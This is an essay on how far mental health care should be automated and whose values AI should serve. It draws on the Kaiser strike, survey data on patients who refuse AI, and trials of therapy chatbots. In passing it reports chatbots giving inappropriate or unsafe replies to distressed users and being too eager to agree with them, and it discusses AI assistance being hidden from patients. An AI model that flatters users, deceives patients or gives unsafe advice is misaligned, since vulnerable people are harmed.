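# Whose values an AI should serve in health care when affected communities disagree about automation

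## The question, the parties and a worked case

Health services have begun to use software for work their staff used to do: booking appointments, writing up notes, sorting referrals, reading scans and, in some places, talking with patients about their distress. Patients, their communities, clinicians and the wider public disagree about how much of this work should be automated. Some people want the software because it is available at night, when no one else is. Others don't want it used in their own care, and some of those think it shouldn't be used in anyone's. Somebody still has to decide what an AI does in a clinic, and any decision will suit one idea of good care better than another. The ethical question is whose values the AI should serve and how much weight each party's view deserves.

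The question is especially hard in mental health care. In psychotherapy, unlike in most of medicine, the conversation is the treatment, so a patient who objects to talking with a machine is objecting to the treatment itself.

On 18 March 2026 about 2,400 mental health workers in Northern California went on strike for a day against Kaiser Permanente, a health system that both insures people and treats them. They feared that Kaiser was replacing therapists with AI, according to AP's *2,400 Kaiser mental health professionals strike in Northern California over AI concerns*. Kaiser called the claim false. Much of the dispute was about triage, the sorting of patients by need and urgency. Ilana Marcucci-Morris, a social worker who joined the strike, said in NPR's *AI in the mental health care workforce is met with fear, pushback* (2026) that licensed clinicians used to screen each new patient for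 10 to 15 minutes, but that now unlicensed operators read from a script or the patient fills in an online "e-visit". Kaiser told NPR that it was evaluating AI tools from Limbic, a British company, but was not using them.

In July therapists took their complaint to San Francisco's Board of Supervisors. Kaiser did not attend the hearing, but KQED's *‘Unacceptable’: San Francisco Officials Question Kaiser’s Approach to AI in Mental Health* reported Kaiser's reply that the e-visit is just one way to get care and that every screen shows a phone number for a live person. A city resolution followed in early September, opposing, among other things, a contract proposal that would let Kaiser refer more patients to AI-based therapy platforms. KALW's *SF Supervisors push back on Kaiser’s use of AI in mental health care* (2026) reported that the two sides still had no contract after more than a year of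 talks.

This dispute is only partly about machines. The operators who follow a script are people, and the strikers also objected to layoffs and outsourcing. Not all the strikers wanted AI removed. The therapist Harimandir Khalsa, for example, argued on NPR only that clinicians should keep their part in deciding what level of care a patient needs.

### The ladder of automation

Automation means having software do a task in care that a person would otherwise do. An online form with one fixed rule counts, and so does a large language model, the kind of AI that produces fluent text and powers chatbots such as ChatGPT. Uses range from office work to parts of the therapist's own job. NHS Providers' *Demystifying clinical AI in mental health* (2026), a guide for managers in England's National Health Service (NHS), lists examples across this range. Limbic has a stake in the guide's subject, since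 its logo appears in the guide and its products supply several of the examples.

The lowest level of automation is booking, where software offers a slot, moves an appointment or answers a simple query. In *Mental Health Services*, a written answer to the UK Parliament, junior health minister Ahmed (2025) named these tasks and the updating of clinical notes as suitable for AI, which was to complement care by people, not replace it.

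NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* defines an "ambient scribe" as a tool that records what patient and clinician say to each other and turns the speech into a structured note or a letter. NHS England's *Using AI enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings* includes a script in which the clinician tells the patient that he or she will review and edit the notes and that the tool makes no decisions about care. People disagree about whether note-taking is a clinical use. In the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *AI and Mental Health Care* (2025), Hank Greely, who studies the law and ethics of new biomedical technologies, asks whether a therapist who writes up a session with a general chatbot is using "AI in mental health care". NHS Providers lists note-taking under clinical uses, though its definition of clinical AI leaves it out.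 The label may matter little to a patient who does not want a machine recording the session. The Royal College of Psychiatrists and NHS England are writing separate guidance on these tools for people with mental health needs or learning disabilities and for neurodivergent people. RCPsych (2026) gives the reasons as privacy, trust and capacity, meaning a person's ability to make a given decision.

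The rung above notes is risk prediction and triage, where software begins to affect who gets help, how soon and from whom. Tools on this rung vary widely. At one NHS trust, a chatbot asks people a branching series of questions before their first appointment and passes the answers to a clinician. The trust says in the AI and Digital Regulations Service's *Using an AI Chatbot to ease staff shortages and improve patient care* that the chatbot makes no clinical decisions. Other software does sort people, such as a referral tool described by NHS Providers that sends every patient who scores above 15 on the PHQ-9, a depression questionnaire, to a specialist service. The tool cannot distinguish a long-standing condition already under treatment from a sudden crisis. On hospital wards, other systems use cameras and software to alert staff when a patient leaves bed or spends a long time in a high-risk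 area.

Software may suggest treatment to a clinician, who remains free to ignore the suggestions. It may propose a care plan or predict how a patient will respond to a medicine. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Therabot Is In* describes systems that prompt a therapist during a session to show more empathy or to ask about something the client has just said.

At the next level of automation, the patient deals with the software directly, while a therapist remains in charge of the treatment. Ross Harper, the head of Limbic, gave NPR the example of a patient who lies awake at 3 a.m., opens the company's chatbot and starts on exercises from cognitive behavioural therapy, a structured treatment that works on habits of thought and action. In Bradford, according to NHS Providers, a talking therapies service offers this chatbot between sessions and to people on the waiting list, and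 practitioners can see which exercises a patient has completed and whether any sign of risk came up. Such uses count as automation here even when the service is closed and the chatbot takes over nobody's task, because a person would do the same work if the service had one on duty. *Conversational AI should fill the white space in mental health care* favours them because they fill gaps rather than replace therapists.

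The most automated option is therapy by chatbot alone. *Large language models could change the future of behavioral healthcare* describes software that would assess the patient, pick a treatment and deliver the whole course with no human intervention. In *AI Agents Are Coming*, Schuster, Plessen and colleagues distinguish this from a system that does most of a therapist's work and calls in a person for crises and unclear cases. People also take their troubles to ChatGPT and similar products on their own initiative, which is different from a service making a chatbot part of a patient's care.

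A higher place on the ladder means that software does more of the therapist's work, but it is only a rough guide to danger. An error in triage can leave someone at risk of suicide on a waiting list, even though the patient may never have talked to a machine. *A Framework for Automation in Psychotherapy* (Imel, Creed, Kious and colleagues, 2026) divides the field differently, into four categories: chatbots that use only lines written in advance by people, AI that evaluates therapists' sessions, AI that assists a therapist, and AI that provides therapy itself. This scheme puts scripted and free-talking chatbots at opposite ends, even if both keep a patient company at night. The scheme matters for consent because, according to the University of Utah's *How far can automation and AI support psychotherapy?*, users and even health systems often cannot tell which kind they are using.

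### The parties

Patients have the most direct stake, because they disclose things they may have told no one else and they are the ones who get better or do not.

Patients also belong to affected communities, groups whose members share a stake in how care is given, such as the users of a particular service, a cultural group or a faith. A community can have reasons to object to automation that its members would not raise individually, such as a history with psychiatry or a teaching about who may offer counsel. It can also have reasons to favour automation. Bradford's service introduced an intake chatbot partly because it had been failing to reach older adults, LGBTQIA+ people and people from minority ethnic backgrounds.

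Clinicians are accountable for the care and apply clinical norms, the standards of good care set by professional evidence, guidelines and practice. They could also lose their jobs to automation, which gives them an interest in the outcome but does not make their objections wrong. They also disagree with one another. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences put the same questions to a range of experts without seeking consensus. Arthur Kleinman, a psychiatrist and anthropologist, answered that a human being must always be "in the loop", supervising the AI and able to step in. Greely said the answer depends on evidence nobody has yet. The psychologist Robert Levenson wondered whether clients might one day refuse a human therapist who worked without an AI.

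The wider public pays for health care, and any member of it may be a patient next year. San Francisco's supervisors had this kind of standing in the Kaiser dispute because the city and other public employers had paid Kaiser $508 million in premiums the year before to cover more than 39,000 employees and retirees.

The last party is the developer, the company that builds and sells the tool. *Empowering service users, the public, and providers to determine the future* (2026) argues that the private sector has had an outsized role in shaping AI for mental health care, and that most discussion has focused on whether the tools are safe and effective while neglecting who decides on their use.

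### Where values enter

There are three points at which somebody's values become part of the care that a patient receives.

Somebody chooses an AI's defaults, though most patients will never learn that anyone did. A default is what happens to a patient, or what an AI does, when nobody has chosen otherwise. In the referral tool described above, somebody picked the number 15, and that choice reflects a view about who needs a specialist. Somebody at Kaiser decided to show a phone number on every screen of the e-visit. A chatbot's developer has to decide whether it offers to connect a reluctant-sounding patient with a person or waits for the patient to ask.

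Another decision is whether a service buys and uses a tool. At the NHS trust with the intake chatbot, the clinicians who want a product file a request. A digital team then questions them about the need for it, questions the developer about security and standards, and checks whether the product is legally a medical device. The requesting team assesses the risks to personal data, and two management groups have the final say. Patients have no part in the process as the case study describes it, but South London and Maudsley, a large mental health trust, invites representatives of its patients and carers to its AI reference group. Managers told NHS Providers that, even after a purchase, it is often up to the individual clinician whether a patient moves to a new tool. The Kaiser union is trying to influence the service's decision through a labour contract, and the city is trying to do so as a large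 customer.

The third is the law, which applies to every service at once. In Britain, software with a medical purpose counts as a medical device. Manufacturers declare for themselves that products in the lowest risk class meet the rules, but an approved outside body has to assess products in the higher classes. These rules govern what a company may sell. A legislature can go further and forbid a use, as some US states have begun to do with AI therapy, or it can leave the use legal and give patients a right to decline it.

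### Refusing for oneself and objecting for everyone

A personal refusal is a patient's demand to keep automation out of their own care. It may cover every task or only one, such as recording sessions. The patient is asking for human-only care, in which people do the tasks the patient objects to automating, and is not asking for anything on behalf of other patients.

A general objection is the view that services should not use a given kind of automation in anyone's care. Exempting a person who holds this view does not satisfy them, because the chatbot would still treat everyone else.

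The difference lies in what a person demands, which is not always clear from their reasons. In one English trust's pilot of AI notes, some patients declined because of AI's environmental impact. That concern extends well beyond their own appointments, but they refused only for themselves.

### An invented case

The following case is invented, and its numbers are chosen for easy arithmetic.

A public mental health service has 1,000 patients and may adopt three tools: AI that writes session notes, AI that triages patients, and a chatbot that supports patients between sessions. Of the patients, 700 favour adopting the tools, 200 are indifferent, and 100 reject any automation. Of those 100, 60 refuse the tools only for themselves, while 40 object to their use for anyone.

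Automation frees two clinician hours per patient a year. The saving is the same for every patient.

| Position | Patients | Clinician hours freed each year by automating their care |
|---|---|---|
| Favour the tools | 700 | 1,400 |
| Indifferent | 200 | 400 |
| Refuse for themselves only | 60 | 120 |
| Object to use for anyone | 40 | 80 |
| All patients | 1,000 | 2,000 |

The service frees 2,000 hours if it automates everyone's care, 1,800 if it gives human-only care to all 100 people who reject automation and automates the rest, and none if it adopts no automation.

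The law permits all three tools, and the service can adopt all, some or none of them. The service has not yet decided which, if any, to adopt, or what happens to a patient who expresses no choice.

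## Who rejects automation in mental health care, and why

In the invented service, 100 of the 1,000 patients reject any automation. None of the surveys described here measured that group in real life. Pollsters have mostly asked about chatbots or "AI" in general, and seldom about booking software or AI note-taking, so they know much more about attitudes to the higher levels of automation than to the lower ones. They have also variously asked whether AI should have a role in anyone's care, whether it does people good, whether the respondent would use it, and whether the respondent already does. The share of people who look like refusers ranges from about a third to about three-quarters, depending on the question.

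### How the question changes the answer

The closest thing to a count of general objections is a Pew Research Center survey, *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (Kennedy, Yam and colleagues, 2025), in which 5,023 US adults said how large a role AI should play in ten areas of life. For "providing mental health support to people", 46% chose at least a small role, including 11% who wanted a big one, while 36% chose no role at all. Most of the others were unsure. More people opposed any role for AI in selecting jurors (47%) and in advising people about their faith in God (73%). Respondents who chose "no role at all" for mental health support may not want a law against it, and may not have been thinking of administrative uses such as appointment reminders.

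A year later, in June 2026, Pew instead asked 3,488 US adults whether chatbots help or hurt the people who use them for support (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026, *Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them for loneliness*). On depression, 36% thought chatbots do more to hurt and 17% thought they do more to help. The balance was similar for loneliness (39% hurt, 19% help) and closer for stress (29% hurt, 22% help). The 36% for depression matches the previous year's figure only by chance. A person can think chatbots do more harm than good and still believe adults should be free to use them, or think they help and still object to them.

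The answers on depression varied by age and ethnicity, as this table of percentages shows. The table leaves out people who answered "neither" or did not answer, and its figures for Asian adults cover only English speakers.

| Group | More hurt | More help | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 36 | 17 | 33 |
| Ages 18–29 | 41 | 23 | 20 |
| Ages 30–49 | 36 | 20 | 30 |
| Ages 50–64 | 34 | 15 | 35 |
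| Ages 65 and over | 32 | 8 | 46 |
| White | 39 | 14 | 34 |
| Hispanic | 31 | 22 | 32 |
| Black | 25 | 16 | 40 |
| Asian | 26 | 30 | 27 |

Older people here were mainly unsure about the technology, though they are often assumed to be the ones who reject it. Adults under 30 were the most likely to see harm. They are also the most likely to turn to chatbots for emotional support or advice. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) found that one in five do so, compared with one in ten of all adults. Asian adults were the only ethnic group in which "help" came out ahead on any of the three problems. The lead was small for depression but was 37% to 25% for loneliness.

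Results differ again when surveys ask people about their own care. Techopedia's *AI Therapy in 2025* (2025) cites a 2025 YouGov poll in which 11% of Americans would consider AI counselling and 49% were reluctant. Parents are warier still about AI for their children. Harvard Gazette's *Mental health chatbots for kids?* (2026) reports that 76% of 572 US parents were "not too comfortable" or "not comfortable at all" with AI-powered treatment for a child. But in a survey of nearly 31,000 adults in 35 countries, led by Bournemouth University and reported by SoylentNews, 61% were happy to use AI for counselling. The figure for the UK was 41%, which the researchers thought might reflect long waits for mental health services.

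Estimates of how many people already use AI for their mental health vary widely. YouGov found that 4% of Americans had tried a mental health chatbot, while Verasight's *Roughly three-quarters have never turned to AI for mental-health support* (2025) found that 22% had used any AI tool for mental health or emotional support. In Britain, Mental Health UK's *Over one in three using AI Chatbots for mental health support* put the share using chatbots for this purpose at 37% of adults and 64% of those aged 25 to 34. The estimates vary partly because of wording, since many people who confide in ChatGPT would not say they had tried a mental health chatbot, and partly because use differs by age. HealthDay's *One-Third Of Young Adults Have Used AI Chatbots For Mental Health Help* (2026) reports 34% among Americans aged 18 to 24.

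Whether people use chatbots is not good evidence of what they want. About half of US adults never use one for anything, but six in ten of those told Gottfried and colleagues that a major reason was lack of interest, which is much weaker than refusal. Many users may have had no person to turn to. Centre for Mental Health's *Unequal benefits, unequal harms* (2026) reports that only around half of people with common mental health problems in England receive treatment.

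### When a human therapist is the alternative

A better test of refusal includes a human option. Sidney Shaw and Darin Bell did this in an August 2026 study, which Psychiatric News' *For Psychotherapy Patients, No AI Is Better Than Any AI* summarises. They asked 201 adults how acceptable they would find five kinds of psychotherapy, and whether they would continue with it. A human therapist conducted all five, but in four of them AI helped the therapist communicate with the patient. The therapy took place by live telehealth or by text, and the therapist either disclosed the AI or hid it.

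Therapy without AI scored 6.57 on a scale from 1 to 7. Disclosed AI lowered the score by 2.89 points in text therapy and 3.09 in telehealth, to a little below the midpoint of 4. Hidden AI lowered it by 4.80 and 4.65 points respectively, to below 2. Disclosing the AI therefore reduced the loss by between 1.6 and 1.9 points, but most of the loss remained. Willingness to continue followed much the same pattern. The pattern held across demographic groups and levels of therapy experience, although people familiar with therapy chatbots rated the disclosed versions slightly higher.

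These effects are large, but they apply to a narrow case. The respondents came from the general population, and people actively looking for a therapist might answer differently. The AI only assisted a human therapist, so the scores don't apply to a chatbot working alone or to software that writes notes. Respondents also didn't have to weigh avoiding AI against a longer wait, because the scenarios varied the medium and the disclosure but not waiting times. In practice, people often face such a trade-off. Young patients in one report cited by Harvard Gazette waited four months on average for an assessment, therapy or medication.

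For *Help-Seeking in the Age of AI* (2026), Ueda, Birnbaum and colleagues surveyed 1,805 US adults aged 18 to 49 in October 2025. They recruited respondents from a commercial online panel with an invitation that did not mention AI. Each respondent imagined having either a mental health concern or suicidal thoughts, then rated seeking help from a professional and from AI on nine pairs of adjectives, such as "useless" and "useful". On a seven-point scale, AI scored 1.7 points lower than professionals for a general concern and 2.0 points lower for suicidal thoughts.

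Yet about 35% of respondents used AI for mental health support at least one day a week. Use was more common among people with symptoms of depression or anxiety, and Black respondents had about twice the odds of white respondents of using it. The 99 heaviest users did not share the general preference for people when the concern was an ordinary one. They rated AI and professionals about equally (5.6 and 5.3, a difference that could easily be chance), but even they preferred a professional for suicidal thoughts. The panel does not represent the country, so the percentages describe only the sample, but the study does show that people can prefer a human therapist and use a chatbot in the same week.

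People also distinguish between tasks, though the best evidence for this is old. Benda, Desai and colleagues (2024), in *Patient Perspectives on AI for Mental Health Care*, surveyed 500 US adults in September 2022, shortly before the release of ChatGPT. Most were comfortable with AI, instead of a professional, recommending general wellness strategies (71%) or talk therapy (66%), but only 25% were comfortable with AI telling someone that they had clinical depression. Reading Turchioe, Desai and colleagues (2024), in *Differing perspectives on artificial intelligence in mental healthcare among patients*, report on the same 500 people, as the month, recruitment platform and demographic counts are identical. The two papers therefore count as one survey. It is too old to measure opinion today, because few of the respondents had ever talked with a chatbot like the current ones, but the papers'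 detail on people's reasons is still useful.

### The reasons people give

YouGov's respondents worried mainly about AI's lack of human understanding (53%), misleading or harmful advice (50%) and risks to their data (49%). Some former patients reject automation because of bad experiences of psychiatry, and other people fear that it threatens the human service. One person may have several of these concerns, so resolving one will not always change their mind.

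Better technology could do most to address the worry about **error**. The parents in the Harvard study cared most about accurate diagnosis, the chatbot's empathy, a professional's recommendation and privacy. They cared less about cost, scheduling and waiting time, although these are the usual selling points. People who have experienced mental illness seem to worry more about error. In the 2022 sample, Reading Turchioe and colleagues found that 94% of people who had ever been diagnosed with a mental illness worried about AI making a wrong diagnosis, compared with 87% of people who had not.

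Software that demonstrably made fewer mistakes ought to reassure many of these people, but perhaps not all of them. When the same survey asked about a diagnosis from an AI that was 98% accurate but could not explain itself, 58% of respondents with a history of mental illness and 57% of the others were uncomfortable with it. They had been told the AI was nearly always right, so their discomfort must have had another source, most likely the lack of an explanation. Developers may be able to supply explanations, but responsibility is harder to build into software. When Benda and colleagues asked who would be responsible for an AI's misdiagnosis, 82% of respondents named the health professional, so many patients evidently expect a person to take responsibility for the AI's work.

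**Privacy and surveillance** need different remedies, though they are often treated as one worry. About seven in ten Americans told Gottfried and colleagues that AI would make their personal information less secure. Good engineering can prevent leaks and thefts, but it can do little about a patient's fear that the service itself will lawfully pass the information to someone with power over them. *Elevating the Perspective of People with Lived Experience of Extreme Distress*, part of a longer study of automation in mental health care, describes an app that the UK's Mental Health Foundation was developing for people who use mental health services. The foundation's service-user advisers warned that companies and government agencies, including criminal justice agencies, might obtain users' data, and the foundation halted the project indefinitely. Stronger encryption would not have met their objection,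 but a binding rule about who may see the data might have, if the advisers trusted whoever enforced it.

**Past coercion** underlies that distrust. Some former patients call themselves survivors, meaning that they survived psychiatric treatment as well as illness. The same document describes people who were locked up without legal process, sometimes for life, forcibly sterilised, chained, or used in experiments against their will. Some of this happened within living memory, and some of it continues. A person who has been through anything like it may see a tool that detects distress as a new way for the same institutions to intervene. Improving the tool does not address this complaint, which is about the people who will act on its output. A more accurate prediction of risk could even make things worse by giving staff more confidence in overriding what the patient wants.

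Service users also have reason to think nobody designed these systems with them in mind. Piers Gooding and Timothy Kariotis reviewed 132 studies of algorithmic and data-driven technology in online mental health care. Only four appeared to have substantially involved people who had used mental health services or had lived experience of distress or disability.

Survivors are selective about which automation they refuse. *Elevating the Perspective* describes commentators with lived experience as more ambivalent about digital technology than governments, industry and professional bodies are. Some have built tools of their own. Patricia Deegan, a psychologist who has used mental health services, developed CommonGround, a program that patients fill in with help from a peer worker before seeing a professional about medication. It lets them record in their own words what they value and what keeps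 them well. In Kenya, more than 200 people, most of them service users, support one another through a messaging app, outside the official mental health system. Such users' objections are often about control. They might accept a program that they had helped to design and could switch off, but refuse a better one that a hospital had imposed on them. Others would refuse both, though nobody has counted how many.

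**Loss of human contact** covers two complaints that are easy to confuse. The first is about the quality of chatbots' replies, which users describe as generic, robotic and impersonal, according to the literature review in *A bridge, not a destination*. Newer models may already have dealt with much of this. The second is that a chatbot is not a person. A patient who wants another person to know about their grief, and to be affected by it, will not get that from a better-written reply.

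Shaw and Bell's results are some evidence that this second complaint is widespread. In the hidden-AI scenarios the patient would have noticed nothing odd in the conversation, yet respondents rated those scenarios lowest. Anger at deception presumably explains much of that. But ratings were also about three points lower when AI was used openly and a human therapist stayed in charge. The study cannot rule out that respondents simply expected AI-assisted replies to be worse. Still, the results suggest that patients care where a therapist's words come from as well as how they sound.

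Other people are drawn to automation because no human is involved. *Talking to a Human as an Attitudinal Barrier* (Stamatis, Wolfe and colleagues, 2026) points out that shame, stigma and fear of judgement keep many people out of psychotherapy that could help them. In Pew's June 2026 survey, 18% of Americans said one reason they used chatbots was to get health information they were uncomfortable talking about (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026, *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*). Some studies in the literature review found Black participants more open to AI because they saw human practitioners as biased, so a history of bad treatment can lead some patients to prefer software to staff, even though it leads others to refuse it.

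**Replacement of staff** is the fear behind the Kaiser strike, where therapists worried about losing their jobs. Patients worry about losing the option of human care. In the 2022 survey, 69% worried that AI would mean less time with their mental health professional, and 82% that they would not know their professional well. Some people may already be turning to human help less. Research commissioned by the charity Mind and presented in *Experts raise the alarm over rise in use of AI* (2026) found people using chatbots instead of more formal support such as talking therapies. Among the AI users in the help-seeking survey who had ever seen a professional, 28% told Ueda and colleagues that they now did so less often, 14% said more often, and the rest reported no change. These answers rely on memory and cannot show that AI was the cause, since some people had probably finished treatment for other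 reasons.

The fear that a service will replace its therapists with chatbots becomes more reasonable as the technology improves, because a good chatbot is a more tempting replacement than a bad one. Only a commitment to keep enough therapists on staff would address this fear. Letting worried patients opt out of the software would not be enough if the service later lost the therapists needed for human-only care.

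### Whether refusers are a minority

How many people reject AI in mental health care depends on what counts as rejection. In 2025, more than a third of adults in the United States wanted AI kept out of mental health support altogether. A clear majority prefer a person when one is available, including many people who use chatbots every week. The group that matters most for a health service falls between these two and consists of people who would insist on human-only care even if they had to wait for it or might otherwise get no care. That group is probably much smaller than the majority who prefer a person, but none of these surveys measured it directly.

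Willingness to use AI for mental health care also varies between populations. Most parents deciding for their children are unwilling. In the 35-country survey only a minority were unwilling overall, but in its British sample fewer than half were happy to use AI for counselling. *Who Wants to Have an AI Therapist?* (Békés and Aafjes-van Doorn, 2026) compared 451 people in therapy or waiting for it with 520 members of the public and 658 clinicians. The public was the most optimistic about AI chatbots and avatars, and the clinicians were the most sceptical. But a person's general attitude to AI predicted acceptance better than their group did, so being a patient does not seem to determine whether someone accepts an AI therapist. For many people, refusing one is probably part of a wider unease about AI, which a service will not change by improving its own product.

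Most of these studies are likely to undercount refusers. Békés and Aafjes-van Doorn, Benda's team and Ueda's team all recruited through online panels, which people who avoid software on principle are unlikely to join. Pew does better because it recruits by post and interviews some people by telephone, but its June 2026 survey covered only people living outside institutions, which excluded patients on long-stay wards. People with severe illness or a history of compulsory treatment may have the strongest reasons to refuse, but surveys of the general public include too few of them to measure their views.

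For these reasons, the 10% in the invented case has to remain an assumption. To find its own figure, a real service would have to ask its patients about note-taking, triage and the chatbot separately, and tell them how much longer they would wait for a person.

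## What clinical norms can and cannot settle

Health services do not usually choose treatments by counting the patients who like them. They follow clinical norms, the profession's standards of good care. Perhaps they should treat automation the same way, however many patients object to it or ask for it. The argument runs:

1. Care should do patients good.
2. Clinicians and clinical trials are the best guide to what does patients good.
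3. So an AI used in care should follow clinical norms.

The conclusion does not quite follow, because someone could accept both premises and still deny that clinicians should decide how much a benefit is worth to a patient who must give up something else to get it. The argument must also assume that knowing what works settles what to do. That assumption is the weakest part of the argument, but it is easier to judge after looking at the evidence on what works.

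### What counts as doing good

Kaiser and the therapists who went on strike against it would presumably agree that care should do patients good, though they might disagree about what that includes. A trial can measure whether patients have fewer symptoms, but it is less suited to measuring how much they value being heard by a person or keeping a history of psychiatric detention out of a database.

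Medical ethics already covers more than benefit. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (Chandak, Alkin and colleagues, 2026) starts from principlism, a framework that doctors widely use and that has four values: autonomy (going by what the patient wants), beneficence (doing what is best for the patient), nonmaleficence (avoiding foreseeable harm), and justice (fairly balancing one person's good against everyone else's). The framework deliberately does not rank these values, so anyone who holds that only benefit counts has taken a side within medical ethics.

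### What the trials compared

In March 2025 a team at Dartmouth College published the first randomised trial of a therapy chatbot that composes its own replies (Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau, *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*). The team used advertisements on Meta's platforms to recruit 210 adults with depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. It gave 106 of them the chatbot, Therabot, and put the other 104 on a waiting list for it. The app prompted its users every day for four weeks, and they could keep using it without prompts for another four.

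Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (2025) reports four-week depression results on the PHQ-9, which runs from 0 to 27. Scores fell by 6.13 points with Therabot and 2.63 points on the waiting list, so the best estimate of the chatbot's effect is the difference, 3.5 points. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) instead reports an average 51% fall in depression symptoms. That figure compares users with their own earlier scores, so it includes improvement that would have happened without the chatbot.

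The Therabot trial had no group that received therapy from a person. When Nicholas Jacobson, the senior author, told Dartmouth that the results were comparable to those of "gold-standard" cognitive therapy, he was comparing Therabot's users with patients in other studies, who may have differed from them in many ways. Heinz and colleagues list a comparison with in-person therapy as future work.

Jacobson also said that there is no replacement for in-person care, and that the United States has about 1,600 patients with depression or anxiety for every available provider. Almost three-quarters of Therabot's users were receiving no other treatment. For people like them, a waiting list is a realistic comparison. For someone who wants a human therapist and could have one, the trial provides very little evidence about whether Therabot or the therapist would help more.

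A larger trial, in Israel, did include care by a human. Two 2026 papers by Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues almost certainly describe this same trial, since their design, dates and results match so closely. *Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms* reports on 995 distressed university students, and *Attachment, loneliness, and social support as moderators* reports on 977. The researchers randomly assigned students to one of three groups for 12 weeks. The first used Kai, a chatbot that works inside WhatsApp or iMessage. The second attended weekly 90-minute sessions, in groups of about 20, led by a licensed clinical psychologist. The third went on a waiting list. The table shows average scores for the 977 students, where lower scores mean fewer symptoms.

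| Group | Anxiety before | Anxiety after | Depression before | Depression after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kai | 7.22 | 6.31 | 7.64 | 6.72 |
| Group therapy | 7.47 | 8.65 | 8.15 | 7.88 |
| Waiting list | 7.50 | 8.66 | 7.91 | 8.90 |

Kai outperformed group therapy on anxiety by about two points, but less than half of that gap came from Kai's users improving. The rest came from group members' anxiety rising, by as much as that of people on a waiting list who received no treatment. Reichman University's *Therapy at your fingertips* notes that the study took place during prolonged security tensions in Israel, which may explain why anxiety rose. Reducing anxiety at such a time is an achievement, but group therapy was a weak comparison because it did no better against anxiety than the waiting list. On depression, the difference between Kai and group therapy was not statistically significant.

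Most people also don't mean a group of 20 when they talk about seeing a therapist. The trial's registration, ISRCTN's *Testing an AI emotional support companion for university students' psychological wellbeing*, includes a second experiment that would compare Kai with individual face-to-face therapy. Patients who want a human therapist most need that comparison.

Students could join the trial only if they were willing to accept either the chatbot Kai or a group, so it could not have included people who refuse automation. Shoshani and colleagues found that students who sent Kai more messages improved more, and a patient who resents the chatbot will presumably send few. The average benefit to volunteers is therefore a poor guide to what a reluctant patient would gain.

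Smaller trials have had weaker results. In *AI Versus Human-Delivered Online Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Anxiety Symptoms* (2026), neither an AI nor human peer counsellors did significantly better than no intervention in the main analysis. Among people who finished the course, only the peer counsellors did. *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, Novak and colleagues, 2026) randomised 185 adults to a therapy chatbot, ChatGPT or assessments alone and found no significant differences in depression or anxiety. In *Real-World Testing of an Artificial Intelligence Conversational Agent*, a trial of the chatbot Wysa among patients waiting for NHS talking therapy, depression scores changed by about 2.6 points with and without Wysa, though 30 of the 76 patients dropped out of contact. Only 99 of the 625 patients invited agreed to take part.

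These trials are small enough to miss a modest benefit, which is a reason to pool results. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* (2026) pools trial results and reports that chatbots reduced depression by 0.40 standard deviations across ten trials, a small to moderate effect. Across eight trials, their effect on anxiety was close to zero. In the Israeli trial, however, the largest effect was on anxiety, so the evidence is not yet consistent about which problems chatbots help with. This may be partly because researchers have tested very different products. *Efficacy of artificial intelligence-driven conversational agents (chatbots) for mental health promotion* (2026), a review of trials among students, covers both scripted chatbots and ones that write their own replies. It lists comparison groups including waiting lists, information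 materials and other digital tools.

The comparison with human therapists most favourable to AI measured skill. In *A Cognitive Layer Architecture to Support Large-Language Model Performance in Psychotherapy Interactions*, Rollwage, Juchems and colleagues (2026) had 227 people each hold a live session with a licensed cognitive behavioural therapist, an ordinary language model, or the same kind of model with added clinical reasoning software from Limbic. Twenty-two clinicians then rated the transcripts on a standard competence scale without knowing which were which. The models with Limbic's software scored higher than the human therapists, and participants' ratings of the AI and the therapists did not differ significantly.

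Limbic was testing its own product, and a transcript leaves out a therapist's voice and face. A high score for skill also doesn't show that patients recover. The company reports a recovery rate of 52% among the service users with most exposure to its software and 33% among those with less, but the groups were not randomized, and people who keep using an app may differ from those who stop. Even so, the result is a problem for anyone who objects to chatbots only because they think chatbots are bad at therapy. PsyPost's *Study finds AI chatbots can conduct basic therapy sessions but struggle* (2026) reports a less favorable finding from Aarhus University, where chatbots that ran full sessions had trouble adapting to individual users.

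None of these trials compared recovery with a chatbot against recovery with a licensed therapist working one to one. Until one does, patients cannot know from clinical evidence whether the chatbot is just as good or worse.

### How often the replies do harm

During the Therabot trial, staff stepped in 15 times because of safety concerns such as suicidal thoughts, and corrected 13 inappropriate replies, some of which gave medical advice. In the Kai trial, licensed clinicians reviewed the conversations that the software flagged and could contact the student. Both trials therefore tested supervised chatbots, and their results do not apply to a chatbot working alone. Michael Heinz, who led the Therabot study, told Dartmouth that no generative AI was ready to work fully autonomously in mental health.

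That was in March 2025, and models have improved since. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares two versions of ChatGPT's default model on difficult conversations with users who showed signs of delusions, psychosis or mania. The August version gave an acceptable reply about 27% of the time and the October version about 93%. OpenAI chose the test cases because its existing models handled them badly, so the August figure does not mean that most replies to distressed users were unsafe. Because models can change this quickly, a clinical guideline that takes two years to write could easily describe a product that no longer exists.

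Serious harm is hard to study because the conversations that lead to it are rare. OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that 0.15% of users in a given week showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. These percentages represent many people, but a trial with a hundred users might not include one such case. Milder problems are more common. In *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (2026), a survey of people who used chatbots for this purpose, 11% reported a negative experience, such as feeling misunderstood, receiving wrong information or finding the chatbot too eager to agree with them. About 80% viewed these conversations positively, but people put off by a bad experience may have been less likely to take part.

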